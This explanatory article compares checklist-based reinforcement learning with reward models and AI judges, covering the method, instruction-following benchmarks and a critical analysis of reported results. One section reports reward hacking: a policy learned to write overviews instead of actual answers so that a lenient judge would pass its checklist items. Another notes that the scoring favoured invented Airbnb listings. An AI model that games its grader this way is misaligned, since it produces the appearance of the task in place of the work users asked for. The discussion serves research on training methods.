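# Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback compared with reward models

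## What are checklist feedback, reward models and AI judges?

Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) trains language models to follow instructions more exactly. For each instruction in the training data, a language model writes a list of yes/no requirements that a good response should meet. A judge model then grades responses against each requirement, helped by a short program where code can check the requirement exactly. The grades are combined into a single number that guides the training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and compared it with two more familiar kinds of grader: reward models, which learn from examples of preferred responses, and general language models prompted to give one overall score.

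Developers commonly train an assistant in two stages. In instruction finetuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer. A condolence letter or a holiday itinerary has no correct answer to check against, so developers need another way to score it.

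### Three graders, one response

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes an instruction that suits the comparison. It asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must open with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must come after the reviews. Suppose a model writes ten lively reviews, correctly labelled and evenly split, but the fourth review has two sentences and the summary has three.

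A reward model returns one number for this response, say 14.2 (an invented figure). Developers build a reward model by training a language model on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the one that a person or another model preferred. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. In the usual formulation, a logistic function converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that the first response is preferred, so equal scores mean even odds. Only the gap has a meaning, so 14.2 can be judged only against another response's score. The number also doesn't show whether the extra sentences lowered the score, and they may even have raised it if the people who labelled the data liked fuller summaries.

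An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade responses but not trained to do so. A single-score judge grades the whole response at once and might return 85 out of 100. This score is easier to interpret than a reward model's, because the prompt can describe what a response scoring 75 or 100 should look like. The judge still has to determine which requirements matter and how much to lower the score for mistakes, all in one step.

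A checklist gives each requirement, or item, its own verdict. Qin and colleagues split the hotel instruction into eight questions:

1. Does the text include hotel reviews? Yes.
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? Yes.
3. Is each review one sentence long? No.
4. Are five positive and five negative? Yes.
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the number? Yes.
6. Does a summary follow the reviews? Yes.
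7. Is the summary two sentences long? No.
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points? Yes.

Six out of eight gives a score of 0.75 if all items count equally, and the two failed items show where the points were lost. One overlong review is enough for a "no" on the third question. A verifier program, a short piece of code that checks one item exactly, could check the prefix, but the last question needs a judge. Many papers call such a list a rubric, although *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for a wider family that also includes graded scales for general qualities. In practice, an item may have an importance weight, and the judge in RLCF scores each item from 0 to 100, whereas Qin and colleagues ask for a yes or no.

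Viswanathan and colleagues show some actual scores from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, next to scores from a checklist. The checklist's programs and its judge have separate columns.

| Prompt | Response | Reward model | Single-score judge | Checklist: program | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a greeting into Spanish | Correct translation | 25.5 | 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
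| | Garbled mix of languages | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Write a sentence with "dense" | Fluent sentence about a forest | 33.1 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| | Another fluent sentence about a forest | 8.0 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects fire-service command | Coherent explanation | 77.2 | 100 | none | 83.6 |
| | Explanation that breaks into another language | 0.0 | 0.0 | none | 13.6 |

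The single-score judge and the program both gave full marks to gibberish in the translation case, and only the item-by-item judge detected the problem. The reward model scored two sentences about a forest very differently, though most readers would call them equally good. However, these few examples were chosen to make a point, and the reward model did rank the sound response first in both pairs where the other response was broken.

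### From grades to training

The language model in training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts those probabilities.

One way to train a policy using a grader's scores is through preference pairs. A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Any of the three graders can label a pair by scoring both responses and choosing the one with the higher score. Researchers can therefore compare the graders fairly cleanly by keeping the prompts and training method the same and changing only the grader.

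Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on fixed pairs of this kind and needs no grader while it runs. It compares the policy π with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(r)/π₀(r) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The size of the grader's original scores does not appear anywhere in the formula. Once the pairs exist, a narrow win and a landslide count the same.

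In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses throughout training and the grader scores them. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each response's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If four attempts at the hotel task meet eight, six, six and four of the eight items, the average is six, so the best attempt becomes more likely, the worst becomes less likely and the middle two have no effect. If a single-score judge gives all four attempts 100, they provide no training signal. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with sixteen responses per prompt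 and verifier programs as the grader.

In the original RLCF experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from the starting model, graded them once, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Despite the method's name, they did not use online reinforcement learning. They list its absence as a limitation and leave online algorithms to future work. Their results therefore help show which grader picks the most useful pairs, but not how reliable a checklist remains as the policy adapts to it.

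### Where the idea came from

The first written criteria used in this kind of training were fixed lists. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent from 2022, learned from human judgments about whether it had broken particular rules. In the same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced much of the human labelling with a model that compared responses using written principles. In UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, a judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Viswanathan and colleagues average those four ratings when they use the scheme as a baseline.

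All of these lists stay the same whatever the user asks. A principle about honesty doesn't help much in checking that a summary has two sentences, and "instruction following" as one rating out of five has the same problem as a single-score judge, on a smaller scale.

Programs offered a way to grade responses against the particular request. In AutoIF (2024), Dong and colleagues had a model write programs for checking responses, then used test cases and model-based filters to discard the bad ones. Code can check only some requirements. It can count paragraphs or find a keyword, but it cannot tell whether a letter is tactful.

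Checklists written for a single instruction were first used in evaluation. Qin and colleagues had experts write theirs by hand, and found that three human annotators agreed more often when answering the separate questions than when giving a mark from 1 to 5, particularly on the harder instructions. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the checklists. Exact agreement between judge and human preferences rose from 46.4% with direct scoring to 52.2% with generated checklists, though the judge still differed from people almost half the time. Cook and colleagues also used the checklists to help a model revise its own answers and pick the best of several. Viswanathan and colleagues believe they were the first to use such checklists in reinforcement learning.

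### The benchmarks and what they measure

Much of the argument over checklists depends on the five benchmarks that Viswanathan and colleagues used to test their models. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response obeys specific constraints. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general helpfulness on the sort of requests people send to chatbots.

**IFEval** (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) is a set of 541 prompts built around 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, a compulsory keyword or a ban on commas. Strict accuracy checks the response as written. Loose accuracy also checks versions without the first line, the last line or the markdown asterisks, and accepts the response if any version passes. This avoids failing a response over a harmless "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an essay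 that meets its word limit only when its opening line is removed. Both measures are calculated at prompt level, where the response must meet every constraint, and at instruction level, where each constraint counts separately.

InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. GPT-4 answers the questions, and the score is the share of all answers that are "yes". A response earns partial credit if only some of its answers are "yes". Because the score pools all the questions, an instruction with eight questions counts four times as much as one with two. The easy set averages fewer than three questions per instruction, and the hard set averages more than six.

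**FollowBench.** Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start from a plain request and add one constraint at a time, up to level 5. "Recommend 5 films" becomes five Chinese films, then five Chinese films from before 1990. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or the pattern of given examples, and some instructions mix several types. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints met, and the hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every one. The two can lie well apart: in the original tests, a GPT-4 model scored 72.3% soft but 61.9% hard at level 5. A further measure, CSL, counts how many consecutive levels a model clears starting from level 1. (Viswanathan and colleagues gloss CSL as a proportion of constraints, but their values of around 3 fit only the original definition.)

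Programs grade some FollowBench answers and a GPT-4 judge grades the rest. On 100 sampled cases, the judge's constraint-by-constraint verdicts agreed with expert humans 88% of the time, compared with 67% for a general quality score out of ten. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of grading each constraint separately, because Jiang and colleagues counted any quality score above five as a verdict that the response met every constraint.

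**AlpacaEval** uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the model's win rate. The win rate depends heavily on verbosity. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

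**Arena-Hard** (Li and colleagues, 2024) also measures a win rate, against an early version of GPT-4. Its style-controlled score corrects for formatting as well as length. This correction lowers the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for the main RLCF experiments, from 51.3% to 42.8%.

These tests are becoming outdated. Pyatkin and colleagues described IFEval as saturated by mid-2025, with some models of only 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%, and suspected that developers had overfitted to its 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, and leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Arena-Hard's baseline is also outdated. If a 7-billion-parameter model can match it, a current frontier model presumably wins most comparisons, which leaves little room to distinguish between frontier models.

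Frontier models still fail some constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section of a document. When every constraint applied to the whole response, as in IFEval and IFBench, no model they tested scored above 0.85. This is indirect evidence about the older benchmarks, because LIFT's tasks are new and carry more constraints.

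The older tests are still useful for small policies. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval and FollowBench alongside IFBench. Before RLCF training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.5% on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure and 71.4% on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, which left plenty of room for a better grader to raise the scores.

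## How does a checklist become a training signal?

Viswanathan and colleagues took the instructions for RLCF from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and AI chatbots, and removed any that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and later graded the responses, so the method needs no human labels. The policy is the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

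The policy generates two responses to each instruction, and the judge scores both against every checklist item. DPO treats the response with the higher weighted mean score as the chosen one. Before training, a filter removes pairs that would provide little training signal.

### Writing the checklist

In RLCF, a checklist is a set of yes/no questions for which a response is acceptable if every answer is "yes" and unacceptable otherwise. The list must therefore cover everything important and add nothing that the instruction doesn't imply. Viswanathan and colleagues call these qualities comprehensiveness and naturalness. They also want items to be objective, so that a machine can check them, and atomic, meaning that each covers one aspect of quality.

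RLCF uses easily checked items because Huang and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a bad response often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. This argument fits online training better than RLCF, because in RLCF the grader only ranks two responses. Marking the worse response 30 points too high has the same effect on the ranking as marking the better one 30 points too low.

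A language model can write a checklist in two ways. The direct method is to give the model the instruction and ask for a checklist, as Cook and colleagues did for evaluation. This is simple, but the items may just restate parts of the instruction. In the candidate-based method, four small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) first answer the instruction. A large model then reads these answers, which vary in quality, writes a checklist of all the ways they might fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues used this method to build their training set, WildChecklists, which they released with their code and trained models when the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

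The checklists can go well beyond the request. For the question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, only the first item (weight 100) is about whether the text explains the effect. The others are about whether it flows logically (90), covers several effects (80), avoids irrelevant information (75) and is concise (75). The user didn't ask for these other qualities. Most people would probably welcome them, but a firefighter with dyspraxia might have preferred a long answer.

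A checklist can also omit something the user asked for. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for Airbnbs in Singapore for two people at under 5,000 pesos a night. None of the three checklist items covers the price. They check whether the response lists Airbnbs in Singapore, whether each one takes two people, and whether the text offers useful tips if live listings are unavailable.

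### The universal requirement

In early experiments, a policy trained on the checklists alone sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Suppose someone asks for a wedding speech that welcomes the guests, tells a story about the groom and ends with a toast. The policy might reply that the speech opens with a warm welcome, moves on to a funny story from the groom's student days and closes by inviting everyone to raise a glass. A lenient judge could answer "yes" to a checklist question about each part, even though the policy never wrote the speech.

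Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving the response. Sun and colleagues had reported a similar problem in 2023 with reward models that take written instructions, and addressed it by always adding three hand-picked instructions. RLCF adds one item, the universal requirement, to every checklist and gives it a weight of 100. This item requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

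An overview should fail the first half of that question. The item is still a compromise. It puts two criteria into one question, which breaks the rule that items should be atomic, and its influence shrinks as the checklist grows. It makes up a third of the score alongside two other items of weight 100, but only a tenth alongside nine. It therefore gives the least protection on long checklists, where a policy has the most items to satisfy. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often the overviews appeared before and after the change, so it is hard to know how much of the problem the item removed.

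### Grading the responses

The policy samples its two responses at a temperature of 1.3 and a top-p of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and above 1, less likely words come up more often. Top-p limits each choice to the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. The high temperature makes it more likely that the two responses differ enough to compare usefully. It probably also explains why some responses in the translation and dyspraxia examples collapsed into a mix of languages. A pair containing such a response mostly teaches the policy to avoid gibberish and does little to teach it the finer points of the instruction.

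For each item, the judge reads the instruction, the response and the question, and returns a number from 0 to 100. The grading prompt describes five points on the scale: 100 for an optimal response, 75 for one that a professional would accept but could improve slightly, 50 for one that works but has notable flaws, 25 for one that shows awareness of the requirement but handles it badly, and 0 for one that fails or contains a critical error.

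The prompt includes a worked example to show that each item should be scored separately. A user asks for a vegan meat substitute suitable for someone allergic to soy and gluten, with an explanation that is both factually detailed and funny. A response that explains at length why mushrooms taste of umami but contains no jokes still earns 100 on the item about factual detail. It should lose points for the missing humour only on the item about humour.

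Some overlap seems likely in practice, because the same prompt opens with three general criteria, two of them from the universal requirement, and the instruction to ignore qualities that the question doesn't imply comes only near the end. A rambling response might therefore lose a few points on every item. This may be a second defence against padding and overviews, but it would make the item scores less independent than they look.

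The scale also suits some questions better than others. A score of 60 makes sense for "Is the letter tactful?" because tact comes in degrees. But the answer to "Does the text contain the word 'dense'?" is either yes or no, so a score of 60 can only reflect the judge's uncertainty.

A language model can give a different score each time it judges the same response, so RLCF samples 25 scores for every item and takes the mean. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the mean of 25 independent samples has a standard deviation of 15/√25, or 3 points. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, though. A judge that miscounts a 130-word paragraph as 100 words will probably make the same mistake in all 25 samples. The repeated sampling also makes judging the most compute-intensive part of the pipeline.

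Verifier programs are meant to catch some of the consistent errors, since language models are poor at counting letters and spotting exact strings. Viswanathan and colleagues prompt a model to write a short Python function for an item, but only if the item concerns syntax or format and code can check it perfectly. Otherwise the model must leave the item to a "human collaborator", described in the prompt as a reliable and cheap expert, and the prompt suggests doing this 95% of the time. The expert doesn't exist, and was presumably invented so that the model would decline more readily. The AI judge evaluates these items.

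The prompt gives two examples to show which requirements a function can check. A function can check whether a text contains any Arabic by looking for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode, but not whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because there are too many ways to describe those exams.

If a program runs successfully on a response, a pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0. RLCF averages this number with the judge's score, giving each equal weight. This limits the effect of faulty programs, which RLCF, unlike AutoIF, doesn't test. For example, a program that searches for "dense" without checking for whole words would wrongly accept a sentence about condensed milk, but a low score from the judge could reduce the item's score from 100 to as little as 50. However, a response that fails an exact and correct test can still receive up to 50 points for the item.

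### A worked example

The prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'" shows how the scores combine. The first two items and their weights come from the real checklist, but the other numbers are invented. Response A is a decent sentence that uses the word. Response B is a slightly more elegant sentence about a thick forest, but it doesn't use "dense".

On the first item, the program gives A 100 and B 0. The judge gives A 96 and B 60, which is too high for B. The averages are 98 for A and 30 for B. The other two items have no program, so their scores come from the judge alone.

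| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "dense" | 100 | 98 | 30 |
| Coherent and grammatical | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| **Weighted mean** | | **89.3** | **67.7** |

The weighted mean multiplies each item's score sᵢ by its weight wᵢ, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted average for response A is (100 × 98 + 75 × 90 + 100 × 80) / 275 = 89.3, and for response B it is (100 × 30 + 75 × 95 + 100 × 85) / 275 = 67.7. A becomes the chosen response even though B scored higher on two of the three items.

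Without the program, A would have scored 88.5 and B 78.6. The ranking would be the same, and so would the pair, since DPO uses only the ranking. Here the program widens the gap, which affects whether the pair passes the filter. In other pairs it can reverse the ranking.

B's score of 67.7 also shows how far the reward departs from the definition of a checklist. Under that definition, B is unacceptable because it fails the one thing the user asked for, but the weighted mean still gives it partial credit. On a longer list, the failure would lower the score even less. With ten equally weighted items, a score of 0 on one of them takes ten points off the overall score, and a response can make that up by averaging about 11 points more than its rival on the other nine. The importance weights reduce this problem only if the model that wrote the checklist gave the vital item a high weight. Later researchers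 have tried other ways of combining items. For example, *Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, weights each item by how well it separates the candidate responses.

The Airbnb example is scored in the same way, but without the universal requirement. One response offers "a few hypothetical examples" of listings. It scores 100 and 47.9 on the two items with a weight of 100, and 85.2 on the item about useful tips, which has a weight of 75, for a weighted average of 77.0. The other response apologises and objects that pesos are a confusing currency for prices in Singapore. It scores 0, 0 and 60.6, for an average of 16.5. The policy therefore learns to prefer made-up listings to an objection about currency. A traveller might share that preference, but would presumably want real places within the budget, and none of the three items rewards staying within the budget.

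### Choosing which pairs to keep

Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, and a model learns little from such a pair. RLCF therefore ranks pairs by the largest gap between the two responses' scores on any single checklist item and trains on only the top 40%. In the worked example, the gaps are 68, 5 and 5 points, so the pair is ranked by the 68-point gap.

Ranking response pairs by their largest gap on any one checklist item favours pairs where one response clearly fails an item. Ranking them by the difference in overall scores is less selective, because a 15-point difference might come from one clear failure or from a slight preference on every item, which is harder to learn from.

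One weakness of the filter is that it can keep pairs whose overall scores are nearly equal. Suppose one response scores 90 and 30 on two equally weighted items, while the other scores 30 and 88 (again, invented figures). The 60-point gap on the first item could easily get the pair through the filter. Yet the overall scores are 60 and 59, so a single point decides which response the policy learns to prefer, and DPO treats the pair the same way as one with a large overall gap.

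Viswanathan and colleagues tested both rules while varying the share of pairs they discarded. When they discarded 20% or 40%, the choice of rule made almost no difference to scores on FollowBench and InFoBench. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks. They conclude that the method's success comes from the checklist scores rather than the filtering rule, and that training benefits from keeping some of the harder, closer pairs.

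The first conclusion seems sound, and it makes the comparison with reward models easier to interpret. A reward model doesn't score individual checklist items, so Viswanathan and colleagues had to filter its pairs by the difference in overall score. If the two filtering rules are interchangeable at moderate levels of filtering, the use of different rules probably doesn't explain a difference in results between checklists and reward models.

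The second conclusion is less certain, because discarding 90% of the pairs also leaves much less to train on. The standard setting keeps 40% of 130,000 pairs, or about 52,000. RLCF makes two passes (epochs) through them in batches of 1,024, which comes to roughly 100 updates of the policy. With 10% of the pairs and the same settings, there would be about 25 updates, so the policy may have done badly simply because it had too little training. A fairer test would compare 13,000 clear-cut pairs with 13,000 pairs chosen at random.

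The DPO stage took about three hours per model on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors, whereas grading took days. The pairs are fixed once grading ends, so other models can be trained on them too. Viswanathan and colleagues report that RLCF also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct through off-policy training, which uses responses that a different model wrote.

### Do better checklists produce better models?

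Viswanathan and colleagues compared the direct and candidate-based methods first by rating the checklists and then by training on them. For the ratings, they generated checklists for 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o rated them all without being shown which method had produced each one, and the researchers rated 50 from the easy set by hand.

| | Candidate-based (by hand) | Direct (by hand) | Candidate-based (GPT-4o) | Direct (GPT-4o) |
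|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Atomicity | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Objectiveness | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |

In both sets of ratings, the candidate-based lists score higher overall and on objectiveness, while the direct lists score slightly higher on naturalness. The naturalness result makes sense, since a list of possible failures is more likely to stray from what the user said. The two sets favour different lists on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe the trends as consistent. This disagreement matters because reading other models' answers ought to help most with comprehensiveness. The human raters also found many compound questions in the direct lists, while GPT-4o found hardly any. The different samples could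 explain part of this, or GPT-4o may be bad at noticing when one question contains two.

The overall preference in the manual comparison was 28 lists to 19, a split that could easily arise by chance. GPT-4o's preference, 256 to 203, is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from only one model.

The training results are more informative. Here Viswanathan and colleagues ran RLCF with each kind of checklist and tested the resulting policies:

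| | Starting model | Direct checklists | Candidate-based checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt level, loose | 75.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, prompt level, strict | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, instruction level, loose | 81.8 | 81.5 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, instruction level, strict | 79.9 | 77.9 | 80.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, soft satisfaction | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
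| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

On InFoBench the method of writing the checklist made no real difference, and either kind raised the score by about six points. On FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, the direct checklists delivered a gain of 1.4 points and the candidate-based ones 3.9. On IFEval the direct checklists left the policy slightly worse than before. (Viswanathan and colleagues give its IFEval average as 76.9, but the four scores in the table average 75.8, so the candidate-based lead is probably 2.8 points rather than 1.7.)

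"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" describes candidate-based checklists as crucial to making RLCF work. This claim is fair for IFEval but too strong for InFoBench. The difference may be because InFoBench's questions break an instruction into its stated parts, roughly as a direct checklist does. A policy trained on direct checklists is therefore trained on criteria very like those in the test.

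The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The table has no error bars, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that their trained models varied moderately on IFEval, so small differences there are likely to be noise. The largest IFEval gap between the two kinds of checklist, 3.1 points on the strict prompt-level measure, is about 17 of the 541 prompts. Still, the candidate-based version scores higher on all six IFEval and FollowBench measures, so a real advantage is more likely than not, even though measures from the same benchmark overlap.

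Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that training may depend on detailed, objective items. The second is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through instruction training, so a checklist that restates the prompt gives it little new information, while a list of likely failures gives it more. The source of the candidate answers makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible. Four small models from the policy's own family wrote them, including one the same size as the policy, so their mistakes probably resemble those the policy still makes. If so, candidates from an unrelated or much stronger model might produce less useful checklists, and the lists would need rewriting as the policy improved.

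## Does checklist feedback train better models than learned reward models?

Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with two reward models. RLCF produced better policies than both on tests of specific constraints, but one of the reward models did better on general chat. Other researchers have since trained judges on preference data to write and apply checklists, and these judges produce better policies than RLCF's prompted checklists on most benchmarks used to compare them.

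### The main experiment

Every policy in the comparison starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generates its own pairs of responses to the WildChat instructions, and trains with the same DPO settings. Only the grader differs. The two reward models are Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, which has 8 billion and combines several rewards into one number. Both score well on RewardBench, which tests whether a grader prefers the better of two responses. In July 2025, Skywork ranked fourth on RewardBench's leaderboard and ArmoRM ranked 24th. Earlier researchers had also used ArmoRM successfully in preference training.

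Each grader labels the pairs and also determines which ones the policy learns from, because the filter keeps the pairs with the largest gaps. The policies therefore train on partly different instructions. That seems fair, since finding useful pairs is part of what a grader is for. But a grader can produce a poor policy even when most of its labels are right, if its largest gaps are on the wrong pairs.

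| | Starting model | Skywork | ArmoRM | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, mean of four measures | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| FollowBench, consecutive levels (CSL) | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
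| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

(The Skywork policy's four IFEval scores average 76.4, so the published mean of 76.0 is probably a slip.)

Of the three graders, only RLCF produced a policy that improved on every row. Its advantage is clearest on FollowBench, where it raised the hard satisfaction rate by 3.9 points, about a third of the gap to GPT-4's 83.7%. Both reward models lowered that rate. The RLCF policy also scored higher than the other two at each of the five difficulty levels. It gained 1.2 points over the starting model at level 1, where a request has a single constraint, and 7.4 points at level 5.

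Compared with the starting model, the Skywork policy did worst on the easiest tasks. Its hard satisfaction rate fell from 87.4% to 79.6% at level 1 but rose two points at level 5. Skywork's labels therefore seem to have made the policy worse at simple requests, rather than just failing to teach it to handle many constraints.

The graders produce similar results on InFoBench. RLCF leads ArmoRM by 0.6 points, or about 14 of the benchmark's 2,250 questions, and the two policies score the same on the easy set. The case for checklists over reward models therefore depends mostly on FollowBench and IFEval.

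### Where the reward models did better

The title *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* is broader than the results. The Skywork policy scored highest on all four chat measures. On AlpacaEval it gained 11.3 points, against 2.7 for RLCF. Some of that lead reflects longer answers, since correcting for length cuts it from 8.6 points to 4.4, but that is still more than RLCF gained on either AlpacaEval measure. ArmoRM's policy also beat RLCF's on both measures. A developer who cared mainly about chat would have had good reason to choose Skywork.

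On IFEval, RLCF raised the prompt-level loose score from 75.0% to 77.3%, but the strict score only rose from 72.5% to 72.6%, a difference of one prompt out of 541. The loose score ignores a first or last line that breaks a constraint, so the RLCF policy may have become better at meeting constraints in the body of a response while also adding more introductions and sign-offs.

Skywork's policy shows the same pattern more strongly. Its loose prompt-level score rose slightly, to 75.8%, while its strict score fell to 68.0%, widening the gap between them from 2.5 points in the starting model to 7.8. The policy did worse than the starting model on the strict measures, consistent with the "notable regression" on IFEval that Viswanathan and colleagues describe, but better on both loose measures. Whether this counts as damage depends on how the output is used. An extra opening line is harmless in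 a chat window but a nuisance when a program pastes the output straight into a web page.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Viswanathan and colleagues report one score per policy and benchmark, with no error bars or repeated training runs. For a score near 75% on 541 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is roughly 1.9 points. Comparing two policies on the same prompts removes some of this error, but retraining with a different random seed would add some back. The 2.3-point gain on the loose prompt-level measure could easily shrink or vanish if the experiment were repeated.

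The FollowBench gain is harder to dismiss as noise because RLCF is ahead at all five levels. The levels aren't independent, since each one builds on the same initial requests, but noise would more likely produce gains at some levels and losses at others, as happened with the reward models.

### The size of the judge

The checklist judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is nearly three times the size of Skywork and nine times the size of ArmoRM. The experiment therefore changes both the kind of feedback and the size of the judge, so in principle the larger model could account for all of the improvement.

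Two baselines count against that explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues finetuned the policy to imitate responses from the same 72B model, which made it worse on all three constraint benchmarks and lowered its Arena-Hard score from 51.3% to 32.6%. Using the 72B model as a single-score judge also produced a weaker policy than RLCF did. So a large model isn't enough by itself. But the comparison didn't include a reward model with 72 billion parameters, so it can't show that a checklist is better than a reward model of equal size.

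### Other starting models

RLCF did less well on Qwen2.5-7B, the policy before instruction training. It raised the mean IFEval score from 38.7% to 46.2% and FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary finetuning on WildChat reached 55.8% on FollowBench. RLCF also lowered the style-controlled Arena-Hard score from 24.1% to 21.6%, so the claim that it improves every benchmark holds only for the instruction-trained model. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't test the reward models on Qwen2.5-7B.

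The Llama and OLMo results don't settle the question either. In the NeurIPS abstract, Viswanathan and colleagues claim that RLCF improves these models, but not that it improves them more than a reward model would. The evidence that checklists beat reward models therefore comes mainly from one 7-billion-parameter policy.

### A second measurement

Later researchers have used RLCF as a baseline, and most of them copied its published scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, also downloaded the released RLCF model and tested it with the official evaluation scripts. It scored 81.5% on InFoBench, compared with the published 84.1%. They also list a score of 76.0% for the starting model beside its published 78.1%, and the lower score appears to have been re-measured in the same way.

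If so, the repeat supports RLCF fairly well. Its gain over the starting model was 6.0 points in the original tests and 5.5 in the repeat. The absolute scores changed by more than two points, though, perhaps because InFoBench relies on a language model to answer its questions. RLCF's 0.6-point lead over ArmoRM is negligible, since testing the same two models twice changed the difference between them by half a point.

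It also makes later tables harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues didn't re-test the Skywork and ArmoRM policies. They list their own InFoBench score of 83.0% beside ArmoRM's published 83.5%, but the two scores come from different measurements, so the difference means little.

### Judges that learn to write checklists

RLCF prompts a general model to write and apply its checklists. Liu and colleagues instead trained two models to do this, both starting from Qwen3-8B, and called the pair Rubric-RM. For each preference pair in the training data, a language model reads the instruction and both responses, then writes a checklist that would explain the preference. Some items are "hard rules", which restate explicit constraints, and others are "principles", which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same language model then judges the pair using the checklist. If it chooses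 the rejected response, Liu and colleagues discard the checklist.

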